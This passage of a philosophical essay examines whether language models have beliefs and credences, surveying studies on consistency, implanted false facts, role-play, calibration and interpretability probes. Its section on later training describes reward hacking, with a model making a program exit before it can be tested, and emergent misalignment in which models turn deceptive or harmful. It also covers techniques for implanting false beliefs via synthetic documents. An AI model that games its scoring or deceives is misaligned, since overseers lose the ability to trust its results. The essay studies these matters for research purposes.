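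Better evidence comes from *agents*, systems in which a model uses tools such as code editors over many steps. A coding agent divides a task into parts, writes a plan, runs tests and revises the plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by the agent's goals and its beliefs about the code. But users set the agent's goals, many sessions begin with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's habits may be a patchwork left by different stages of training.

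Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A slight change to a question can change a model's answer a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly holds that people talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation. The second reply is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. This may be true, but an interpreter who allows for insincere answers can reconcile almost any set of inconsistent answers with stable beliefs.

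In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave interpretationism a testable form. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Because predictions can be better or worse, the definition leaves some vagueness about which systems qualify.

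Chalmers's *thought logging* is more ambitious. The system would take a description of a model's computation, and perhaps of its surroundings, and print a running list of the model's *propositional attitudes*, such as beliefs, goals and credences. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

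A log of a model's attitudes has to record whole propositions, because the concepts of killing and humans could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". It can't record every attitude, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests recording only active or significant ones. Lewis admitted that nobody could interpret a real person like Karl, his example, from complete physical knowledge. The task is more realistic for a neural network, because researchers can inspect every weight and activation.

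### Asking the same thing in different ways

The simplest behavioural tests check whether a model's answers are consistent. A researcher rewords a question, or asks whether a statement is true and then whether its negation is true. A model that answers "Yes" to both "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" and "Is the Great Wall of China invisible from the Moon?" may just tend to say "Yes", so neither answer is good evidence of a belief.

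Chalmers describes how researchers altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model even produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it believed the tower was there. But when a reworded prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The researchers seem to have changed how the model responds to the tower's name without giving it a general belief about where the tower is.

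A few inconsistencies don't show that a model has no beliefs, since people also answer differently when a question is reframed. Smolin and Wilder therefore ask whether a single number can predict a model's answers to many questions about the same thing. Their cases concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. They asked the model 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Some questions asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a decision under a stated rule. The rule could set a threshold for acting, specify how bad each kind of mistake is, or offer a bet. For example, acting above a probability of one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

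They assume that the model has a degree of belief z in each case, and that the probability P of choosing an action depends on it as follows:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = α + β × ln [z / (1 − z)].

The numbers α and β are fixed for each question, and only z varies from case to case. This restriction matters because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough. Here, P can only rise steadily or fall steadily as z rises, as one would expect of an agent that acts when it is confident enough.

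Smolin and Wilder estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. They remained accurate for kinds of question and subjects that hadn't been used to fit the formula. Adding a second number didn't detectably improve them. Less capable models were much less predictable.

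This is strong evidence of a stable pattern, and by Goldstein and Lederman's definition it supports ascribing beliefs to these models. But a hospital calculator that computed one risk score and displayed it in 16 formats would pass the same test perfectly. An interpretationist can either accept that the calculator has a very thin sort of belief or require success over a wider range of behaviour. It is also less certain what z represents than what its value is. All 16 questions about a patient concern kidney disease, but z might be the model's estimate of what a doctor would conclude, rather than of whether the patient has the disease. To distinguish the two, researchers would need cases in which doctors are usually wrong.

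### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs they had implanted themselves. They put 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, usually one at a time. Some described plausible events just before or after the end of the model's training data. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than the correct inverse square law.

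They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was a prompt, the most persuasive of 20 that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters particular associations in the weights. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*, which trained the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. These were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

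The first group of tests measured whether the model used the false claim in tasks only distantly related to it. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers. Models that were given a prompt or trained on documents generally used the false claims in these tasks, though less so for the most implausible ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them.

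The second group of tests challenged the claim. Researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that relied on the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Claims implanted by a prompt often did not survive these tests. Those implanted by documents mostly did, except for some of the least plausible, and the model sometimes argued for them against its opponent. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference.

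Two comparisons show why direct questions aren't enough to tell whether a model believes a claim. When researchers told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on direct questions, but poorly once they also told it to examine its reasoning. When they trained models on rewordings of a single description instead of varied documents, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of distant consequences. Rehearsing a claim can produce the right answers to questions about it without connecting the claim to anything else.

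The tests also gave conflicting results. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Internal probes that separate true from false statements classified many of the prompted claims as true, although models abandoned those claims when challenged. Stricter probes, trained partly on implanted claims, identified nearly all the falsehoods except the most plausible ones from the documents. Slocum and colleagues warn that this might not show disbelief, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have relied on those words.

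These experiments are much better than asking a model what it thinks. They show that an implanted claim can play much the same role in a model's behaviour as ordinary knowledge, but they can't establish what either is about. For example, a model writing code for a smart oven will set it to 450°F whether it believes that cakes bake at that temperature or only that people say they do.

### Beliefs and later training

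In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next, which Slocum and colleagues had not tested. They studied *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before anyone can test it. Models that learn to do this sometimes become deceptive or harmful in unrelated ways, which is called *emergent misalignment*. If the training prompts say that hacking is acceptable in this case, emergent misalignment largely disappears.

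Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by giving a model a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, maintained this view in debate, and rated its own hacking more favourably than the original model did. By these behavioural tests, it believed that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour.

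Jose and Stastny then trained the model to hack. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. The method did shape later learning in another case, where the documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, that model also judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could add a new association but couldn't override the existing one between hacking and misbehaviour. They used only one model and one training environment, so this explanation is tentative.

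An interpretationist needn't agree that the implanted beliefs are "shallow". A man may sincerely believe that bluffing at poker is harmless and still become less honest after a year of playing for a living. How training changes someone isn't obviously part of what he believes. But the result does show that a belief may predict a model's answers in a debate and yet fail to predict the effects of further training.

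### Playing a part

Role-play poses a harder problem, because an actor who stays in character may do everything a believer would. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing historical figures, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light. They presented a false claim of this sort as the model's own statement, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often the model defended it. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

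They compared three kinds of training. The first used 300 question-and-answer examples in character. The second, *character training*, taught the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The third produced emergent misalignment, and the claims in that case included denials of historical atrocities. A probe measured how far the false claims moved towards the truths inside the network, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

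| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim | Movement towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.124 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

From the first two columns of results alone, an interpreter would have about as much reason to ascribe the false beliefs after character training as after emergent misalignment. The probe suggests a difference, since the claims moved more than twice as far in the misaligned model. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The behavioural comparison isn't quite fair either, because the historical characters kept a prompt telling them who they were, and giving in to a challenge could have meant disobeying it.

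*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. Models trained to believe they were worthless mentioned their own needs less often than models trained to believe they had worth. The gap was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of results, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 for two other pairs of beliefs. Describing a persona to a model, without any fine-tuning, reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The researchers conclude that the effects come from the belief and don't depend on fine-tuning, but both methods could instead be making the model play someone with that belief.

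An interpretationist can handle some role-play by asking who holds the belief. The same network might play Darwin in one conversation and an ordinary assistant in another, and only Darwin would believe in the aether. This fits the proposal to treat each conversation as a separate agent. Smolin and Wilder found that the degree of belief they inferred could change during a single stretch of reasoning, so the interpretationist may even have to distinguish between stages of one conversation.

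Dividing a model into narrower agents leaves the interpreter less behaviour to go on for each one. If the interpreter posits a new agent for every inconsistency, no inconsistency can count against an ascription of belief. A reasonable limit is to posit a separate agent only where its beliefs predict a good range of further behaviour, including behaviour that the prompt doesn't describe.

### Is there one correct log?

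*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract from a 2026 conference, raises an old objection to thought logging. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation assigns to it. But several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpretation, even the assumption that the system is ideally rational. There would then be no single sequence of thoughts to recover, and a log's contents would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints.

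Chalmers's chess log can illustrate this. Suppose one program wants to win and knows the rules, while another wants to lose and believes that a player who delivers checkmate loses. Both will play the same moves, but their logs will record different goals and different predictions of what the queen's move is likely to achieve. Charity is a reason to prefer the first log if the program has learned from thousands of chess books, nearly all of which explain who wins. An interpreter could also tell the program the rules, which should make the second program start playing badly. It will keep playing well only if it distrusts what people tell it, and the interpreter then has to add this distrust to the log.

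Dennett's defence relies on bad interpretations tending to grow in this way. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list and still predicts them well. The pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it. By this standard, the number z that Smolin and Wilder inferred picks out a real pattern, since one number per case captures much of the information in 16 answers. The first interpretation of Karl also does better on simplicity, because it needs only one value for £12 and the second needs two.

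This is a good reply to the charge that interpreters can find any beliefs they like, but it doesn't guarantee a single interpretation. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might differ substantially and do equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. How much this matters depends on where the interpretations differ. A log would still be useful if it left open whether the program's credence is 0.8 or 0.75, but not if it left open whether the program wants to win.

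Lewis would bring in the rest of the physical facts. Someone who could see inside the chess program might find a component whose activity rises as checkmate approaches, and later stages that choose moves to raise it. But the interpreter could label that component "chance of winning" in a program that wants to win, or "chance of losing" in a program that wants to lose. Knowing the wiring rules out many interpretations, including any that requires a calculation the program never performs, but it doesn't rule out either of these. The program's history helps more in choosing between them, because it includes the books from which the program learned the rules, but an interpreter who uses that history is no longer relying on effects alone.

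### Does charity make content depend on an interpreter?

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to charity itself in *Holism* (1992). Interpreters may assume that people are mostly rational and right, much as a doctor may assume that a patient with a cough has a common illness. The doctor's assumption is good policy, but it isn't part of what makes the diagnosis true. If charity is such a policy, it is a way to find out what Karl believes, but it leaves open what his believing it consists in. If charity is instead part of what makes the ascription true, then Karl's beliefs depend on the standards of whoever interprets him, and content is not a natural fact about him.

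The second half of the objection seems hasty. A set of points on a graph has a line of best fit whether or not anyone draws it. The points and a criterion, such as minimising the sum of squared errors, determine the line. Interpretationists can say the same about belief. An interpretation assigns propositions, credences and values to a system, and one assignment may satisfy their criterion best even if nobody interprets the system.

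The rationality criterion can also be stated without presupposing content. "Choose the action with the highest expected value" describes a mathematical relation between credences, values and actions, so an interpreter can check whether a proposed assignment of credences and values satisfies it without assuming that the system already believes anything. Charity about evidence is harder to state this way, because the interpreter has to say what a given input is evidence *for*.

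Fodor and Lepore can still ask why one criterion should count and not another. A statistician who fits a line by minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones will often get a different result, and neither line is uniquely correct. Lewis thought the right constraints came from our ordinary understanding of what a person is. That is a reasonable source for interpreting Karl, but less so for a language model, which may have nothing corresponding to a person's lasting memory or settled desires.

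A more cautious response drops the claim that interpretation makes beliefs true. Chalmers defines a *quasi-belief* by the conditions that interpretationists give for belief, but *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) explains that he is stipulating what a new word means, not offering a theory of belief. Smolin and Wilder likewise set aside whether interpretationism is right about the nature of belief and ask only whether ascribing beliefs helps predict what models do. Fodor and Lepore's objection doesn't apply to this restricted claim.

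DeVita complains that explanations in terms of quasi-attitudes are hollow, because they describe a system *as if* it had beliefs and may miss what happens inside it. For example, we can describe a robot vacuum cleaner as wanting to clean the floor, but that isn't how it works. The complaint is fair if the aim is to understand a mechanism. But a record of an agent's quasi-goals that reliably predicted theft would still be useful to someone deciding whether to let the agent manage a bank account.

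Such a record would be reliable only for the kinds of behaviour and conditions that someone had checked. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the quasi-belief that reward hacking is acceptable correctly predicted what the model would say in a debate. But anyone who used it to predict the effects of training the model to hack would have expected a safer model than the one that resulted.

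## Do output probabilities measure degrees of belief?

To find out how confident Karl is that Ash will win, an interpreter has to study his choices. A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, but these are probabilities of words, and a credence concerns a proposition. If someone asks a model whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, it doesn't follow that the model is 70 per cent confident that the Wall is visible.

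Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who ascribe credences to models usually mean it literally, as a description of real states that help explain what the model does. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

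### From words to propositions

All the usual methods depend on the formula that turns logits into probabilities, which is called *softmax*. The user can adjust it with a number T, the *temperature*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

As before, zᵢ is the logit of token i. A higher T makes the probabilities more even, and a lower T favours the likeliest tokens more strongly. Researchers then extract a number in one of three ways:

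- *The yes/no ratio.* They ask whether p is the case, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
- *Stated confidence.* They ask the model how confident it is that p, and it writes something like "75%".
- *Agreement across samples.* They ask the same question many times. If 95 of 100 answers to "Who directed *Fight Club*?" name David Fincher, they take the model's credence in that answer to be about 0.95.

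Keeling and Street object that the user's settings affect the results. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.2 at temperature 1, "yes" has 0.78 of their combined probability. With the same weights and logits, that share would be 0.65 at temperature 2 and 0.92 at temperature 0.5. They suggest using the training temperature, typically 1, and sampling from the full distribution. This makes the numbers less arbitrary, but they still want a reason to think that the numbers reflect credences.

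The yes/no ratio also depends on which words count as yes or no. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and do the same for dissenting. Keeling and Street point out that "probably" expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of its own. They see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.7 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably".

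Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out so that they can still ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences. This gives odd results in some cases. If a model assigned a probability of 0.05 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and nearly all the rest to "I'm not sure", its ratio would be 0.83, although it would hardly ever answer "yes" or "no".

### Two credences that sum to 1.22

Here is an invented example. A researcher asks a model about some proposition p, and then about its negation:

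| Question | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Yes/no ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that p? | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Is it the case that not-p? | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

Credences in p and not-p should sum to 1, but these sum to 1.22. Someone who bet accordingly would pay £0.78 for a ticket worth £1 if p is true and £0.44 for a ticket worth £1 if p is false. She would spend £1.22 on two tickets that together always pay £1.

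The model may have incoherent beliefs, as people often do. On Hofweber and colleagues' definition, credences that break the rules of probability are still credences, though they count against the model's rationality.

Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a model *ought* to be coherent depends on its training. A belief is defective if it is false, but the states of a purely pre-trained model are defective only if they predict text badly. Since the training text contradicts itself, nothing requires such a model to be coherent, and its states aren't beliefs. Training for truthfulness can change this, because the model's states are then also defective if they are false. Hofweber and colleagues admit that training on human ratings may connect a model only to what the raters believe.

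For a model that does aim at truth, they rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce scores each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squares. The credences in the example score about 0.25 if p is true and 0.91 if p is false. Lowering both by the same amount, to 0.67 and 0.33, makes them sum to 1 and reduces the scores to 0.22 and 0.89, so the coherent credences are closer to the truth whether p is true or false. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth in every case.

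Alternatively, the model may have no belief about p and only be forecasting text. Then 0.7 is its estimate of how often "yes" follows the question whether p, and 0.4 is its estimate of how often "yes" follows the question whether not-p. People may ask the negative question mainly when they expect the listener to agree. Each forecast is a valid probability distribution over tokens, and the rules of probability don't fix the sum of the chances of "yes" after two different questions. They would require the two numbers to sum to 1 only if the numbers were credences in p and not-p.

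Alternatively, the model's belief may be coherent and the ratio may be a bad measure of it. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.68 in p, and so 0.32 in not-p, but also leans towards saying "yes" to any question. If this lean adds 0.51 to the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", the ratios come out at 0.78 and 0.44. But this fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because we can always choose values for two unknowns to fit two numbers. The explanation would be more credible if the same lean also explained the model's answers about many other propositions.

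### What is the number a probability of?

A probability of 0.7 for "yes" may therefore reflect confidence in a fact, a forecast of text or a preference for one wording over another, and we can't tell which from the number alone. This is the first horn of the dilemma about describing effects. If we describe the output only as a number attached to a token, that description fits several accounts of what the model represents.

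Hofweber and colleagues describe the output more specifically, as *assent* to p. But "yes" expresses assent, and the question concerns p, only because of what the words mean in English. The researcher therefore supplies the proposition, though this isn't circular. The ratio is supposed to measure how strongly the model believes p, assuming that the relevant internal state is about p. A model that was 70 per cent confident that the Wall is visible could have the same ratio as one that was certain that 70 per cent of people say it is.

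The number can still be good evidence if we have independent reasons to think it tracks confidence. Researchers test for *coherence*, which the example lacks, and *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 80 per cent of the claims a model gives a probability of 0.8 are true.

### Measuring one model twice

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a version of the example's test in practice. They used 160 items, such as two sentences where the second might follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. For each item, they asked whether each of the three labels applied, and then whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the sum of the two yes/no ratios in a pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. The sum of the two stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.122 on average.

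The two methods also tended to err in opposite directions. By the yes/no ratio, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs and accepted both in only 4. By its stated probabilities, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. If the model has a single set of credences, at least one of these methods mismeasures them. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly due to the method rather than the model's underlying judgement.

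The wording of the questions explains only part of this. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that putting "not" into a question can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. This might explain why the stated probabilities leaned towards "yes", since most of that lean came from the negated questions, but it can't explain why the yes/no ratio leaned towards "no". The lean towards "no" was even stronger when Li and colleagues avoided "not" by asking whether one of the other two labels applied.

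A constant bias towards "no" doesn't fully explain the ratios either, because the size of the error varied from item to item. But a more flexible correction might work, like the one Smolin and Wilder fitted to each form of question. Their result suggests that a stable quantity can underlie answers that look incoherent before correction.

Incoherence of this size isn't inevitable. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, and it missed by only 0.064. They cite another study in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly complementary probabilities. But when Jev was asked about the three labels in separate questions, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

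Passing a coherence test doesn't show much by itself. A program that gave every label a probability of one third, and every negation two thirds, would be coherent even if it never processed the sentences. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a test which counts only sums above 1 as violations would pass a model that gave hardly any probability to either p or not-p. Such a test would penalise the invented model but miss all 196 pairs in which Qwen answered "no" twice.

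Estimating beliefs from a network's activations instead of its outputs doesn't remove the problem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with probes. For every model and subject, at most 0.206 per cent of the pairs of statements it tested met all four of its conditions for coherence. The test was extremely strict, though, because it allowed errors of only one part in a hundred million.

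### Why pre-trained models are calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the calibration of models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. When purely pre-trained models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, this confidence nearly always matched their accuracy well, and small models did about as well as large ones.

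Keeling and Street objected that nobody could explain why agreement across samples should reveal credences. Nakkiran and colleagues at least explain why it should match accuracy. Suppose that whenever a model is 70 per cent confident in one of two answers, that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss is then −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce the loss to about 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it begins to write, how likely it is to give each answer.

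Nakkiran and colleagues tested this last condition by training a small addition to each model to predict the spread of the model's own answers. Models that learned this easily were better calibrated. When models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they usually couldn't predict their answers in advance, and their calibration was worse.

This is a good explanation, but it doesn't require the model to have any confidence in facts. The model needs information about what it is going to write, and the loss rewards it for matching the answers in its training text. On ordinary trivia, those answers are mostly true, so a good forecast of the text is also a good guide to the truth. If 70 per cent of the relevant text repeated the myth about the Great Wall, the same training would push the model towards repeating it 70 per cent of the time. The model would then be perfectly calibrated to the text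 even though it usually gave a false answer.

### What post-training does to the numbers

Fine-tuning, or *post-training*, usually makes a model less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from about 68 to 73 per cent, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the questions were in the usual chat format.

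The training could have made the models' output probabilities more extreme without making their beliefs more extreme. Suppose a model's evidence makes one answer 60 per cent likely to be right and the only alternative 40 per cent likely. In pre-training, its expected loss is lowest when it gives the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose later training then gives it one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If it keeps the same probabilities, it will earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, but it can earn 0.6 by always giving the likelier answer. The training therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, even if the model's evidence is unchanged. The probability then reflects how often the model should give the answer to earn the most points, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

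Real rewards are more complicated, but many share this feature. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

This account predicts that the kind of training matters, and most of the evidence supports this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one family and found that a version trained to imitate example answers was much better calibrated than one that was also trained on people's preferences between answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training on examples could restore calibration that reinforcement learning had damaged.

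By contrast, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training on examples can itself harm calibration. The two results may be compatible, because the training examples in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same tasks as the tests, whereas those in the multilingual study came from general collections of instructions. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

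Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four possible answers, either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when it appeared as the model's own, depending on the measure of confidence. The researchers attributed both right and wrong answers to the models, and the models' calibration got worse, although one can have some reason to trust an answer one has already given. A learned habit of standing by earlier replies would produce the same pattern without any change in what the model believes about the question.

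Post-training may also make the probabilities depend more on phrasing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrase than the pre-trained version. This strengthens another of Keeling and Street's objections, that any rule for reading a credence from one prompt arbitrarily favours that prompt over others with the same meaning.

### Knowing what a group thinks

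A token probability of 0.6 needn't express any doubt. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would say "yes" to a survey question, and a model has learned this exactly. If asked to answer as a random member of the group, the model should give "yes" a probability of 0.6. If asked whether most members would say "yes", it should give "yes" a probability close to 1. The 0.6 is part of what the model has learned about the group, not the strength of its belief.

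In practice, models' outputs often match such surveys poorly, and how well they match depends on the method. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that models' next-token probabilities were further from the human distribution of opinions than the percentages the models stated when asked for them. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, ICLR 2026) trained probes on models' internal representations to predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions. The probes' predictions matched the real answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' own outputs did. The probes did about as well as fine-tuning the models, with nearly 300 times less computation.

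The information appeared in the middle layers, and Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the *unembedding*, the model's last step, which converts the residual stream into logits. So a model may give the wrong probabilities for a group's answers even though its activations contain enough information to give much more accurate ones. Something similar seems to happen with facts. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the right answer is often among its most likely tokens.

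Poor output probabilities therefore don't show that a model lacks the relevant information. It is harder to say what the activations represent. The probes were trained on real survey answers, so they would pick up anything in the activations that helps predict those answers. This could be a state that represents a group's opinions, or one that represents how members of the group write, which the probe has learned to connect with their opinions. Part of the improvement may also come from the probes learning how survey answers are usually distributed. Even if a state represents the group's opinions, the model need not share them.

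The result is awkward for a theory that derives content from effects on the output alone. If a state represented that 60 per cent of a group say "yes" only by making the model output "yes" 60 per cent of the time, then a state that carried this information wouldn't represent it when the unembedding failed to convert it into the right probabilities. A defender of the theory can also count effects on later layers or, as Yetman does, require only that the model be *able* to use the information.

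Some of the information affects the output. Jahanparast and colleagues found features that respond selectively to particular groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers towards or away from those groups' answers. But a feature could have this effect by representing the people in the group, their opinions or their style of writing.

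## What does steering show about what a state represents?

Jahanparast and colleagues' experiments on features for particular groups invite the inference that if changing a state changes the output in a way related to X, then the state represents X. Much research into the internals of language models depends on this inference.

As it stands, the inference is invalid. Unplugging a calculator changes what it displays for every sum, but the plug doesn't represent addition. Researchers usually have better evidence, because they change one state in a specific way, predict a specific effect, and check that other outputs stay roughly the same. How much the result shows about content depends on how they chose the state, how they changed it, and how they describe the effect.

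### Patching, editing and amplifying

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Chalmers describes their method, *causal tracing*, which relies on *activation patching*, or copying activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its activations. It continues with "Paris".
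2. Run the same prompt again, but corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer continues with "Paris".
3. Repeat the corrupted run, restoring the original activations in one place at a time, and see how far "Paris" recovers.

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. If restoring the activations in one place raises it to 0.5, those activations recover half of the probability that the corruption removed. Restoring the state of the last token just before the output works best, because the model computes its prediction from that state. The next best place is typically in a middle layer, the one researchers altered to make the model say the tower is in Rome.

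Chalmers observes that this method relies "almost wholly on use". The activations in the middle layer count as representing that the tower is in Paris because they lead to the output "Paris". The only fact about their causes that matters is that the prompt named the tower. But a state could lead from the tower's name to "Paris" by representing that the tower is in Paris, that texts about the tower often mention Paris, or merely that "Paris" is a good next word. Chalmers also notes that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, since it treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

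A better case comes from the board game Othello, where a player places a tile to trap the opponent's tiles between it and another of the player's own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues then edited the activations along the directions the probes had found, for example to make a probe read the tile on square e4 as white instead of black. The network's next moves then fit a board with a white tile on e4 better than one with a black tile there.

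This is persuasive because the rules of Othello predict the effects of each edit. Suppose there is a white tile on d4, a black one on e4 and nothing on f4. White can play on f4, because that traps the black tile. If the tile on e4 were white, a move to f4 would trap nothing in that row. An experimenter can work out such consequences for the whole board before editing the network, and a state that merely favoured a few moves would be unlikely to produce them all. But the edit can't show whether the state represents the tile or the sequence of moves that put it there.

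The most famous example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained *sparse autoencoders* on the model's residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to convert a list of activations into a much longer list, almost entirely zeros, and then rebuild the original from it. The largest had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded especially to text that mentioned the bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction in the model, it kept talking about the bridge.

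The match between what activates the unit and what the unit makes the model say is better evidence than the obsessive talk about the bridge, which got the attention. Amplification alone would have shown only that the unit produces such talk. Even this evidence is a little rough, since other bridges can also activate the unit. The researchers also used Claude itself to judge what the units respond to, and it found just under half of them interpretable. A match can't be assumed, because some units respond to one thing and promote another.

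### Truth probes that failed on "not"

Researchers would like to find a direction for truth so they can tell whether a model is lying. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two ways of finding such a direction and concluded that neither worked.

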